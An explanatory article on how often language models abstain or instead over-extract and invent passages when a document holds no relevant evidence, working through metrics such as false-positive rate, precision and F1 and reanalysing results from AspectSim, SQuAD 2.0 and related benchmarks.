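# Whether language models abstain or over-extract when a document contains no relevant evidence

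## The task, the possible errors and how they are counted

Evidence extraction is the task of returning the passages of a given document that bear on a topic, a question or a claim. For example, a lawyer may want every clause of a contract that limits liability, and a fact-checker may want the sentences of a report that support or contradict a claim. A large language model can do this task by taking the document and the request and writing out the passages it selects. If the document contains no such passage, the model should abstain, either by returning an empty result or by stating that the document holds nothing relevant. Researchers have measured how often models abstain and how often they return unrelated or made-up text instead, but the figures are easy to misread without some definitions and a little arithmetic.

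### One notice, two requests

Suppose a small museum posts this notice:

> The Harwick Museum opens at ten every day except Monday. Adults pay six pounds and children enter free. Visitors may take photographs in every room except the textile gallery. A staircase leads from the entrance hall to the upper galleries. The café closes an hour before the museum.

One visitor asks a model for every passage about taking photographs, and the model should return only the third sentence. Another visitor asks for every passage about annual membership, and the model should return nothing because no sentence mentions it. The notice and the membership request form an absent case, which is a pairing of document and request where the reference labels show no relevant passage. Reference labels are the human judgements that researchers score a model against.

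On the membership request, the model can fail by returning the sentence about what adults and children pay. This is a misidentified passage, because the sentence is in the notice but is not relevant to membership. It is also near-miss text, meaning text on the same subject as the request that does not supply what the visitor wanted. The model can also fail by returning "Annual members pay forty pounds and enter free", which is an invented passage because it does not appear in the notice.

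With the photography request, the model can also fail by returning nothing, which counts as missed evidence. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) reports a real case. GPT-4 read a scientific abstract and a claim that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells. It returned an empty list of evidence, although human annotators had marked a sentence of the abstract that contradicts the claim. When given that sentence on its own, the model judged the claim correctly. A model answering the photography request might instead return the whole notice, giving the visitor the right sentence along with four useless ones. Returning an over-long passage like this counts as over-extraction, and so does returning any passage in an absent case.

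Software can catch invented passages by searching the document for the quoted words, as Elbakian and Carton did. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, prevented these errors in advance for aircraft-maintenance and other documents. When the model writes an opening square bracket, it has to copy from the source until the closing bracket, because the software gives zero probability to any next word, or piece of a word, that would not continue a run of text in the source. But both the search and the constraint would accept the sentence about entry prices, because neither tests whether the model should have quoted anything.

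### Counting the errors

The false-positive rate concerns absent cases only:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{absent cases in which the model returns something}}{\text{all absent cases}}$$

Subtracting it from 100% gives the abstention rate on absent cases, which some papers call robustness. Precision and recall count passages:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right passages returned}}{\text{all passages returned}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{right passages returned}}{\text{all relevant passages}}$$

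F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and it stays low unless both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Misidentified and invented passages lower precision, and missed evidence lowers recall. The effect of an over-long passage depends on how much overlap the scorer requires. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026), which tests an older and fairly small language model on commercial contracts, uses a common rule. It divides the number of distinct words shared by the returned text and the reference passage by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and accepts a score of at least 0.5. Under that rule, the whole museum notice fails as a response to the photography request, because it has 40 distinct words and the right sentence has only 11, an overlap of 0.28. The right sentence together with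 the one about the staircase scores 0.55 and passes, so a passage about twice as long as it should be counts as fully correct.

Precision also depends on the unit of counting. In the same contract test, 6,192 of the 30,464 pieces of text that the system returned matched a reference passage, or 20.3%. The official precision was 8.2%, because many of the matching pieces were overlapping versions of one another, and the official formula counts each recovered reference passage once (2,172 in all) but every unmatched piece separately. Both figures are correct, so a reader comparing precision across papers has to know which way each paper counts.

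None of these numbers means much alone, especially the abstention rate. A program that returns an empty result to every request has a false-positive rate of 0% and an abstention rate on absent cases of 100%, but it is useless. This happened in Tekin's test for one rare type of clause, where the system returned nothing on any of the 102 contracts. Its false-positive rate was 0%, but its recall was also 0% because it missed all five relevant passages in the one contract that had them. Its precision was undefined (zero divided by zero).

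Working systems show a milder form of the same trade-off. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, gave models a question with up to ten encyclopedia passages and asked only whether any of them contained the answer. Their hallucination rate is the false-positive rate defined above. Their error rate is the share of questions with a relevant passage for which the model replied that it did not know. The Mistral and Llama 3 models of 2023 and 2024 had lower hallucination rates than Llama 2 and Orca 2, but error rates of up to 74.9%. A comparison based only on hallucination rates would have missed these errors.

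### Why precision falls when evidence is rare

Precision also depends on the mix of requests, so it can change even when the model's behaviour does not. For example, a model might have 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate on two sets of 1,000 requests, one with 700 absent cases and the other with 950. In this example, each request yields at most one extraction, and the model returns nothing when it fails on a request with a relevant passage.

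| | 700 absent cases | 950 absent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a relevant passage | 300 | 50 |
| Right extractions | 270 | 45 |
| Missed evidence | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong extractions | 140 | 190 |
| Precision | 66% | 19% |
| F1 | 76% | 32% |

In the first batch two extractions in three are right. In the second, four in five are wrong. If π stands for the share of requests that do have a relevant passage, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, then

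$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

As π shrinks, the second term makes up most of the denominator, so better recall does little to improve precision. With 950 absent cases, perfect recall would raise precision only from 19% to 21%. To get back to 66%, the model would need a false-positive rate of about 2.5%, an eighth of its current rate. The first batch has a similar share of absent cases to contract review, where 2,938 of the 4,182 questions in Tekin's test are absent cases. A search for one rare topic in a large archive would be more like the second batch.

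The same arithmetic is harsher for tools that check academic references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well models spot made-up entries in bibliographies, so a false positive there is a genuine reference that the checker flags. They take 2% as a realistic share of made-up references at a conference. At that share, only about 16% of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise tool they had not designed, would be right, even though it wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine references. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the made-up references but flagged 70% of the genuine ones, and fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be right. Changing the share between 1% and 5% barely altered the order of the tools, which depends on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, but it does affect whether the tools are worth using.

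Recall and the false-positive rate are therefore safer than precision or F1 for comparisons between tests, but they still depend on more than the model. When Kim and colleagues reworded the prompt in a smaller check with 150 references and four models, the same model's false-positive rate changed by 10 to 37 percentage points, while the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The term "abstention rate" can also mislead. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses it for the share of all requests on which a model abstains, rightly or wrongly. By that definition, the model in the table has an abstention rate of 59% in the first batch, where it abstains on 560 absent cases and 30 others, and about 77% in the second, where it abstains on 765 requests. In both batches, it abstains on 80% of absent cases. The survey's "abstention recall" is closer to the rate on absent cases,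 but its denominator also includes answerable questions that the model got wrong.

### SQuAD 2.0 and the plausible wrong answer

Tests of this behaviour are older than today's language models. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) gave a system a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question, and the system had to mark the stretch of text that answered it. In the first version, every question had an answer in its paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, thought this guarantee was a root cause of systems scoring well despite understanding little. When an answer is guaranteed, a system can choose the stretch of text that seems most related to the question without checking that it is actually an answer.

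Some researchers had already generated unanswerable questions automatically, using methods such as pairing a question with a different paragraph of the same article or swapping a name or number. Rajpurkar and colleagues found these too easy to recognise. For SQuAD 2.0 they hired people to write 53,775 new ones. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and, soon after, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question is what the treaty was called. A system that looks for the name of a legal instrument near the word "treaty" will pick the Act.

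On an unanswerable question, abstaining earned full marks and any other response earned none. The best system of the time had reached an F1 (the overlap in words between each answer and the reference, averaged over questions) of 85.8 on the first version. On the second it reached 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because 48.9% of the test questions had no answer. About half of the wrong answers that systems gave to unanswerable questions were the plausible ones the question writers had identified, and the same was true of the wrong answers that people gave.

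The figures have two limitations. First, Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7% did have an answer, so a system that gave it would have been marked wrong. Second, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, object that people who write questions with the text in front of them tend to reuse its wording, and that the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were artificial. They also describe the SQuAD tests as mostly solved by 2020. Their own question writers saw only the first 100 characters of an article and asked about anything that made them curious. A web search then supplied a Wikipedia article for each question, and between 46% and 82% of the questions, depending on the language, had no answer in it. These unanswerable questions arise by accident, as they do in ordinary use, but the articles may not contain a tempting wrong answer.

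### Returning nothing and declining to answer

In SQuAD 2.0 the answer is a piece of the text, so returning no passage is the same as declining to answer. In other tasks a model can do one without the other. For example, a user might ask what annual membership of the Harwick Museum costs when the notice provided doesn't include that price. The model could correctly extract nothing but still reply "about forty pounds", from memory or by guesswork, which is a groundless answer. It could also quote the sentence on entry prices, which is a false positive, and still properly decline to answer by saying that the notice gives no price for membership.

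Clark and colleagues allowed for this by setting two tasks on each article, selecting a passage and giving a minimal answer, each with its own empty response. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) describes a system for searching research papers on silicon particle detectors. For queries with no supporting passage in the collection, the search step still returned plausible text on neighbouring subjects, especially when it followed links between related terms, but the answering step reliably abstained when the search had found no support. This result counts as a failure at extraction but a success at question answering.

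Good evidence does not guarantee a good verdict either. Elbakian and Carton scored evidence and verdicts separately. GPT-4 gave 41 wrong verdicts on a reading-comprehension test, and in 26 of them it had found most of the relevant evidence. When it gave correct verdicts on a set of health claims, it had found, on average, only 38% of the passages that annotators had marked.

Test designers differ on whether a model may use what it remembers. *GRACE* (2026) counts a response as wrong if it does not warn that the evidence is insufficient, even if the model's remembered answer is true. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) allows models to use memory, so its questions cover additions to the video game Minecraft made after its documents were collected and, as far as the researchers could establish, after the models were trained. One question is how much protection copper horse armour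 gives. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and gave its protection as zero. Llama 3.3 70B, working without any passages, made up a figure of eight points; the true figure is four. Only Gemma's response counts as a correct abstention. When the researchers also accepted denials like Qwen's as abstentions, their findings about newer models and about step-by-step reasoning changed.

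## Sixteen open models asked about topics a document does not discuss

*The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (Hossain, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction directly, whereas DeclineCraft and SQuAD 2.0 asked models to answer questions. Each model received a document and a topic, and had to return the text that discusses the topic, or nothing. The 16 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. In about 4,300 cases the document did not discuss the topic, so the results show how abstention varies with model size on a single task.

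Hossain and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how similar two documents are on one chosen topic, and abstention was a side issue. Two clinical notes about the same patient, for example, can look alike overall and still differ on particular points. In their method, AspectSim, a language model first extracts what each document has on the topic. An embedding model then turns each extract into a list of numbers, and the angle between the two lists gives a similarity score. If one document doesn't discuss the topic, there is nothing to compare, and the score will be meaningless if the language model extracts an unrelated sentence anyway.

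### How GPT-4o chose the absent topics

The test uses 2,120 pairs of documents from five existing collections: news reports of events listed on Wikipedia, abstracts of medical studies, political articles, peer reviews of scientific papers, and opinions about hotels. The two documents in each pair are fairly similar, scoring between 0.6 and 0.9 on a measure of overall similarity. Most of the documents are short, with the news reports, for example, averaging about 20 sentences.

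OpenAI's GPT-4o read both documents and proposed the topics. One prompt asked it for up to 15 topics that both documents discuss, with the relevant sentences from each and a label for how similar those sentences are (highly, somewhat or marginally). A separate prompt asked for topics that one document discusses and the other does not mention "either implicitly or explicitly", with at most two topics per document. For each of these, GPT-4o also had to extract the relevant sentences from the document that discusses the topic and explain why the topic is missing from the other. These topics, labeled Not-Found, make up 4,301 of the 25,836 topics, or about one in six.

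In one pair of hotel reviews, for example, the first mentions valet parking, and the second mentions free buffets and slippery tiles around the pool. A request for passages about parking should return a sentence from the first review and nothing from the second.

The second review has several sentences about other features of the hotel, and a model could mistake one for a match. The SQuAD 2.0 question writers checked for such near-miss text. Nobody did that here, but two documents on closely related subjects will often contain some.

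### How reliable the labels are

If GPT-4o missed a sentence that discusses the topic, correctly extracting that sentence counts as a false positive, so such labeling errors make good models look worse than they are.

Hossain and colleagues checked the labels by having two of the paper's co-authors independently label a random 10% of the dataset (2,536 topics), using the same four labels. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.9 between each annotator and GPT-4o, and between the two annotators.

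This is high agreement, but the published figure covers all four labels together, with no separate figure for Not-Found. Given how common each label is in the dataset, a kappa of 0.9 implies disagreement on about 7% of topics. If the disagreements were spread evenly, about 30 of the roughly 420 absent cases expected in the sample would be in dispute. The true number may be lower, because Hossain and colleagues expect doubtful labels mainly between "somewhat" and "marginally" similar.

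An unrelated test of GPT-4o gives more reason for caution. In *Adapting LLM-SC to Living Sacred Heritage*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) used it to record which of nine aspects, such as crowd management or fair access, came up in visitors' reviews of Pashupatinath Temple in Nepal. They checked its output against human labels for 200 reviews, in which 509 of the 1,800 pairs of review and aspect were marked as present. GPT-4o had a precision of 54.8% and a recall of 52.5%. It therefore missed about 240 aspects that were present, or about 18% of the pairs it treated as absent.

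The error rate is probably lower in the AspectSim labels, because GPT-4o picked the topics itself, so it could choose obvious ones, and it had to justify each absence. Pant and colleagues fixed their nine aspects in advance, and GPT-4o also had to list the people, places and rituals in each review in the same response. Still, their result shows that GPT-4o can miss much of what human readers find in a short text.

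### A prompt that first asks whether the topic is there

The 16 models read each document separately, so that they could not take a sentence from the wrong one. The prompt first asked whether the document discusses the topic. The model had to return an empty list if it answered no, and if it answered yes, it had to extract the single most relevant sentence or, in another version of the prompt, all the relevant sentences. It replied once, with the yes or no in one field and the extracted text in another. For the museum notice and the request about membership, the correct reply would be "No" and an empty list.

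Hossain and colleagues added the yes-or-no question because telling a model only to extract relevant sentences may imply that there are some, and lead it to return loosely related text. This is plausible, but they report no comparison with a prompt that omits the question, so the size of the benefit is unknown. All the abstention rates below come from a prompt that explicitly allows for an absent topic. A user who just asks for "the passages about parking" might well see more false positives.

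### Abstention by model size

The paper reports the abstention rate on absent cases for five groups of models. The third column of the table has the published figures, and the fourth has a recalculation explained below.

| Model size | Models | Abstention rate, as published | Weighted by number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3B | Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 3B | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| 4–8B | Phi-4 4B, Qwen 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 8B | 73.7% | 70.8% |
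| 12–14B | Gemma 3 12B, Phi-4 14B, Qwen 2.5 14B, DeepSeek-R1 14B | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 27–32B | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 76.6% | 73.1% |
| 70–72B | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.4% | 72.6% |

(The two DeepSeek-R1 models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger reasoning model.)

Nearly all the improvement comes between the 1–3B and 4–8B models, where the abstention rate rises by about 50 percentage points, out of a total rise of 53 between the lowest group and the highest. After that, size makes little difference. The 70–72B models have roughly ten or more times as many parameters as the 4–8B models, but their abstention rate is less than two points higher. They still return something in about a quarter of cases where the document does not discuss the topic.

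The 12–14B models abstain about six points less often than the 4–8B models. The drop appears in all five collections and is largest for peer reviews, at 14 points. Each model was tested on thousands of cases where the topic was absent, so chance variation between cases can't explain the drop.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that smaller models tend to over-extract and that larger ones are better at recognising when to abstain. This fairly describes the difference between models of up to 3B and all the others, but the figures give no reason to expect that a model two or nine times the size of an 8B model would do much better. They also describe scale as "improving precision", but the table measures only abstention on absent cases.

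### Why the group averages are hard to interpret

The paper does not report abstention rates for individual models. This matters most for the smallest group, which has two 1B models and one 3B model, because they performed very differently on the final task of scoring similarity. When the models extracted single sentences, the resulting scores' correlation with GPT-4o's labels was about 0.10 for each 1B model but 0.46 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is close to the 0.48 for Phi-4 4B and 0.52 for Mistral 7B.

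Llama 3.2 3B might therefore abstain about as often as the 4–8B models. If its rate were 60%, for example, the two 1B models would have to average about 5% for the group to average the published 23.2%. The big improvement would then be between 1B and 3B. The group average would be the same if all three models abstained about a quarter of the time.

Replies in the wrong format pose a similar problem. The prompt required a strict structure, and a model that can't produce it reliably will sometimes return a reply that software can't read. Hossain and colleagues don't say whether they counted such replies as abstentions, counted them as false positives or left them out. If they counted them as false positives, some of the smallest models' 77% failure rate could come from badly formatted replies in which no passage was extracted.

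The groups differ not only in size but also in model series. The 4–8B group includes two models from Qwen 3, the newest Qwen series in the test, while the 12–14B group has none. One or two models could also be responsible for the drop at 12–14B. The 12–14B models don't seem to be weaker in general, since their average correlation on the similarity task was slightly higher than that of the 4–8B models (0.57 against 0.54).

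### Weighting the average by the number of cases

The published figures are averages that weight the five collections equally, but the number of absent cases in each varies widely: 1,306 for medical abstracts, 1,300 for political articles, 1,239 for news reports, 360 for peer reviews and 96 for hotels. Hotel cases are about 2% of the total but make up a fifth of the average, so each one counts nearly 14 times as much as a political article case. Hotels also have or tie for the highest abstention rate in every size group, which raises the average.

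An average that gives every absent case the same weight is

$$\text{weighted rate} = \frac{\sum_d n_d \, a_d}{\sum_d n_d}$$

where $n_d$ is the number of absent cases in collection $d$ and $a_d$ is the published abstention rate for that collection. The last column of the table applies this formula; the results are not figures from the paper. They are between one and three and a half points lower than the published averages, but the order of the groups is the same.

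On this basis, the 70–72B models returned something in an average of about 1,180 of the 4,301 cases where the topic was absent. The average was about 1,260 for the 4–8B models and about 3,350 for the 1–3B models.

For the 70–72B models, the weighted false-positive rate is 27%. Some of these false positives may be correct extractions, counted as errors because GPT-4o wrongly labeled the topic absent. If 7% of the absent labels were wrong, and the models found a relevant sentence in every one of those cases, the true false-positive rate would be about 22%. If 18% were wrong, as in the temple reviews, it would be about 11%. A label error rate of 18% is unlikely across the whole dataset, because the 70–72B models abstained in 92% of the absent cases on the medical abstracts, so under the same assumption at most 8% of the absent labels there could be wrong.

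### What the models did when the topic was present

On topics that both documents discuss, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B were among the most accurate models, at 38–40% when extracting single sentences, so the larger models' higher abstention rates did not come from returning nothing regardless of topic. The 1B models were worse at recognising when evidence was absent and also worse at finding it when it was present, often missing the relevant sentence or choosing a wrong one.

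The scoring behind the 38–40% accuracy is strict. It appears to count a pair of documents as correct only if the model found the right sentence in both. If mistakes in the two documents were independent, the model would be right about 62–63% of the time on each document. The "right" sentence is also the one GPT-4o chose, and a document may have several good candidates. When models could return several sentences, accuracy often passed 50%. Hossain and colleagues attribute this largely to longer extracts being more likely to overlap with the reference sentence. The contract test was lenient towards over-long passages in the same way.

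Missed evidence was much less common than false positives. The published rates for missed evidence combine all 16 models:

| | Share of cases with missed evidence |
|---|---|
| Documents of up to 25 sentences | 13.2% |
| 26–50 sentences | 7.1% |
| 51–100 sentences | 5.8% |
| More than 100 sentences | 7.8% |
| Relevant sentence early in the document | 6.4% |
| In the middle | 9.3% |
| Late | 14.1% |

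The weighted abstention rates imply that the average model returned something in about 39% of cases where the topic was absent, or 30% without the three smallest models. These models were therefore considerably more likely to return text when the topic was absent than to return nothing when it was present. For a lawyer checking whether a contract contains a certain clause, an empty result is better evidence that the clause is absent than a returned passage is that it is present, at least if the clause is about as likely to be there as not.

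Models returned fewer empty results for long documents than for short ones, but their accuracy fell as documents got longer, and fell sharply beyond 100 sentences. In documents of that length, the sentences that smaller models picked were on average 35 to 40 sentences away from the right one. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to return something loosely related when the right sentence is hard to find. The same tendency could raise the false-positive rate when a long document doesn't discuss the topic, but they don't break down abstention by document length.

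### A smaller test with newer models

All 16 models came out between 2023 and spring 2025. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones on 100 pairs of a search query and a passage from a research paper, 53 of which were absent cases. With a prompt that encouraged broad selections, Mistral Small 2603 returned nothing for only 35 of the 100 passages. Even if all 35 abstentions were correct, it returned something in at least 18 of the 53 absent cases, a false-positive rate of at least 34%. The sample is small, and two co-authors could easily disagree about what is relevant in such technical passages.

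Recski and colleagues also trained a 0.15B-parameter model specifically for this task. It returned nothing for 60 passages, at least seven of which did contain relevant text, and it had the highest precision of any system in their test. It is far smaller than the 1B models that did badly with AspectSim's prompt, so a small model can abstain often if it is trained for the task.

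## Whether argumentative text causes more false positives

In the AspectSim test, abstention varied widely with the kind of text. Hossain and colleagues report overall abstention rates on absent cases of 79.9% for hotel reviews and 77.7% for medical abstracts, but only 57.7% for peer reviews and 50.9% for political articles. They attribute the two lower rates to "multi-perspective and argumentative content". If that is right, searches of opinion pieces or debates should produce more false positives than searches of manuals. The explanation is plausible, but the results for news reports in the same test are evidence against it.

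### How an argument could mislead a model

People who argue a case often leave things unsaid. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Design Challenges for a Multi-Perspective Search Engine*, note that opinion pieces usually imply their answer to a question instead of writing it out. Arguments also mention points that the writer rejects or sets aside. This invented newspaper column does both:

> The council wants the Harwick Museum to charge children two pounds. Supporters say that the roof leaks and repairs cannot wait. They are right about the roof, but a family that stays at home pays for nothing. Nobody is suggesting that the museum sell its paintings. The council should find the money elsewhere.

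Suppose a user asks for passages on visitor numbers. The column gives no figures, but its third sentence implies that visitor numbers would fall, so a model might return that sentence. If the user asks about plans to sell the collection, a model might return the fourth sentence, where the columnist mentions a sale only to say that nobody has proposed one.

Studies of related tasks have found errors like the one about the paintings. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes a comparison of models with human assessors of search results, in which the passages that models wrongly judged relevant often contained words from the query. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a model labeled passages with themes from a codebook and applied several themes more often than expected from the human labels. One recurring error was ignoring exclusions in a theme's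 definition, such as an instruction not to apply the theme where the text merely mentions a mentor's perspective.

The sentence about families staying at home may instead point to a labeling error. GPT-4o was supposed to rule out implied mentions when it chose absent topics, so if the column implies something about visitor numbers, the "absent" label is wrong. Such errors could lower the measured abstention rate for political articles even if the models being tested make no mistakes.

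### News reports and document length

The news reports in the test describe events and are not mainly argumentative, so if this explanation is right, their false-positive rates should be similar to those of the medical abstracts. The table shows the published rates for each kind of text. The last column is a simple average of the five size groups and is up to about two points lower than the published overall figures.

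| Kind of text | Average sentences (first and second document) | 1–3B | 4–8B | 12–14B | 27–32B | 70–72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 8 and 7 | 31.7% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 93.4% | 93.7% | 79.2% |
| Medical abstracts | 12 and 11 | 22.8% | 89.9% | 87.2% | 92.7% | 92.0% | 76.9% |
| Peer reviews | 20 and 20 | 17.7% | 67.1% | 53.2% | 71.6% | 68.3% | 55.6% |
| News reports | 23 and 18 | 19.5% | 64.5% | 58.1% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
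| Political articles | 27 and 43 | 24.3% | 57.2% | 52.7% | 58.9% | 56.9% | 50.0% |

On average, models abstained almost equally often on news reports and peer reviews, even though peer reviews argue for a verdict on a paper and news reports mostly don't. The two kinds of text are also about equally long, so this is the closest thing in the test to a controlled comparison. The 27–32B models did five points better on peer reviews, while the 12–14B models did five points better on news.

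Hotel reviews also fit the explanation poorly. Models abstained most often on them, even though the printed examples are full of concessions (for example, the staff are mostly helpful, but the hotel insists on valet parking) and combine the views of several guests. One of the printed political articles reads largely like a news report about the Capitol Police turning down offers of help before the riot of 6 January 2021.

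Document length fits the figures better. Models in the 4–8B, 27–32B and 70–72B groups abstained less often as the texts got longer, though peer reviews and news are too close in length for their order to mean much. The 12–14B models departed from this pattern by abstaining more often on news than on peer reviews. The 1–3B models also departed from it, abstaining more often on political articles than on medical abstracts, but they seldom abstained on anything.

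A longer document gives a model more sentences to mistake for a match. As a rough model, suppose that each sentence has the same small chance p of misleading the model, independently of the others. The abstention rate for a document of n sentences is then

$$a = (1-p)^n$$

If n is the average length of the two documents, p for the 27–32B models works out to 0.9% for hotel reviews, 0.7% for medical abstracts, 1.7% for peer reviews, 2.0% for news reports and 1.5% for political articles. These models therefore produced slightly fewer false positives per sentence on political articles than on news reports.

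Length explains only part of the gap in abstention between political articles and medical abstracts. If political articles had the same p as medical abstracts, the 27–32B models would have abstained in about 79% of cases instead of 59%, so length would account for 13 of the 34 points. Something other than length makes a sentence in a news report, peer review or political article about twice as likely to cause a false positive as one in a hotel review or medical abstract.

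The way the documents were paired may partly explain why abstention drops so sharply between medical abstracts and the three longer kinds of text, though nobody has tested this. GPT-4o took each absent topic from the other document in the pair. In the printed examples, the two news reports cover the same protests in Algeria, the two political articles cover the same riot, and the two peer reviews appear to assess the same paper. The medical abstracts describe two different trials, and the hotel reviews two different hotels. When both documents are about the same event or paper, a topic from the first is likely to be close to something in the second, so the second contains more near-miss text.

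Better evidence that length matters comes from *ClinTraceBench* (2026), which put 1,500 questions about unstated facts to four models reading dialogues between patients and clinicians. The correct response was always that the information was insufficient. Each model read either the patient's full record or only the latest visit:

| Model | Abstention, latest visit only | Abstention, full record |
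|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 92.6% | 74.7% |

In this test, the questions and the kind of text stayed the same, and all four models abstained less often when given more text, by 9 to 20 points. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the added text came from earlier visits by the same patient and included near-misses. The text was not argumentative, and the models were answering questions, not extracting passages.

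### Broad topics and doubtful labels

The topics may have been broader for some kinds of text than for others, which would make them easier to match by mistake. GPT-4o wrote the topics separately for each pair of documents. One topic for the peer reviews was "Concerns and Assumptions", which would fit a sentence in almost any review, while one for the hotels was "Noise Levels". But the hotels also had "Staff and Service", and all the printed examples are topics that both documents discuss, so we can't tell from them whether the absent topics were broader for some kinds of text. False-positive rates did vary with the request in the contract test, where Tekin found rates ranging from 0% for one type of clause to 100% for six others. Testing this explanation would require rating the breadth of the 4,301 absent topics.

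The quality of the labels is easier to assess, because Hossain and colleagues report agreement for each collection. For political articles, Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the two human annotators was 0.91 and 0.93, as high as for most of the other texts. Peer reviews had the lowest agreement with one of the annotators, at 0.85. These figures give no sign that the labels for political articles were unusually poor.

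Even with these figures, some of the absent labels could be wrong. For the 27–32B models to do as well on political articles as on hotel reviews, about 37% of the absent labels for political articles would have to be wrong, and the models would have to have returned a relevant sentence in every one of those cases. Given how common each label is and a kappa of 0.91 to 0.93, this is possible only if nearly every disagreement between GPT-4o and the annotators was about a topic labeled absent. Wrong labels could account for a few points of the gap, but probably not most of it.

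Labels can be much less reliable when the categories are harder to define. Researchers who analyse interviews or messages often mark each passage with the themes, or codes, that apply to it. A model makes a false positive when it applies a code that the human coders did not. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) traced 66% of a model's false positives on Reddit posts, and 96% on a set of texts about sustainability, to human labels that did not follow the code's written definition. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared how five language-model systems and three people had coded messages from school educators, without knowing who or what had produced each coding. The expert showed no clear preference overall, choosing the human coding 51.5% of the time, and sided with the models on several codes even though the human coders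 agreed with one another.

### Tests on arguments, fallacies and propaganda

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on argumentative text directly, but with a different kind of request. Ten models, from a 1B Llama to GPT-5.2, had to classify sentences about eight controversial subjects, such as abortion and nuclear energy, as an argument for one side, an argument for the other, or no argument. GPT-5.2 did best, with 78.0% accuracy. The most common error was to classify a neutral sentence as an argument, and among the leading models, GPT-5.2 was one of the two most prone to it. For example, models mistook a description of how courts had changed death-penalty procedure for an argument against the death penalty.

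About 56% of the sentences were neutral, so errors on neutral sentences would be common even if models did equally well on all three classes. Pietroń and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for neutral sentences alone, but they link contrast words such as "but" and "although" to about 6,900 errors. In 63% of these, the model had called a neutral sentence an argument. That is only slightly more than the share of neutral sentences in the data, and they don't report how often contrast words appear in sentences that the models got right. The result is therefore only weak evidence that concessions mislead models.

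Some of these errors were also doubtful. One annotator re-examined all 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the original labels under one prompt. The annotator considered 205 of the 442 sentences borderline. The annotator sided with the model on 87 of the 442, which left 355 counted as model errors.

Tests of fallacy detection come closer to isolating the form of an argument, because a fallacy often uses the same pattern of reasoning as a sound argument. For example, citing a climate scientist on climate change is a reasonable appeal to expertise, but citing a talk-show host is a fallacy. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two sound arguments to match each fallacious online comment, one with the same pattern of reasoning and one with a different pattern, keeping the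 subject, length and style similar. Human annotators checked 72 of the same-pattern arguments and confirmed that 67 were sound.

Three language models then had to name the fallacy in each text or say that there was none. All three wrongly assigned the original comment's fallacy to the same-pattern argument more often than to the different-pattern one. The gap was 31 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, 46 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 for Qwen3.6-27B. With length and subject held roughly constant, the pattern of reasoning changed which errors the models made.

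It's less clear that sound arguments with a fallacy's pattern cause more false positives overall. The models also read ordinary comments that the benchmark's makers had labelled as free of fallacies:

| Model | False-positive rate, ordinary comments | False-positive rate, same-pattern sound arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

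When Singh and colleagues changed the prompt to ask only whether the text contained a fallacy, all three models flagged the same-pattern arguments less often than the ordinary comments, reversing the earlier order. The difference was 8 points for Sonnet 5, 33 for Haiku 4.5 and 26 for Qwen.

Singh and colleagues also compared arguments with text that isn't an argument, using a small classifier trained to spot fallacies. It flagged 7 of 13 naturally occurring arguments that were sound but had a fallacy's pattern, 21 of 110 other arguments, and 5 of 85 texts that were not arguments. These results support Hossain and colleagues less than they seem to, because the request was for fallacies and a fallacy is a kind of argument. Any argument is therefore closer to what was requested than a remark about the weather is. When the request is for passages about parking, an argument about taxes is no closer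 to it than a plain report about taxes.

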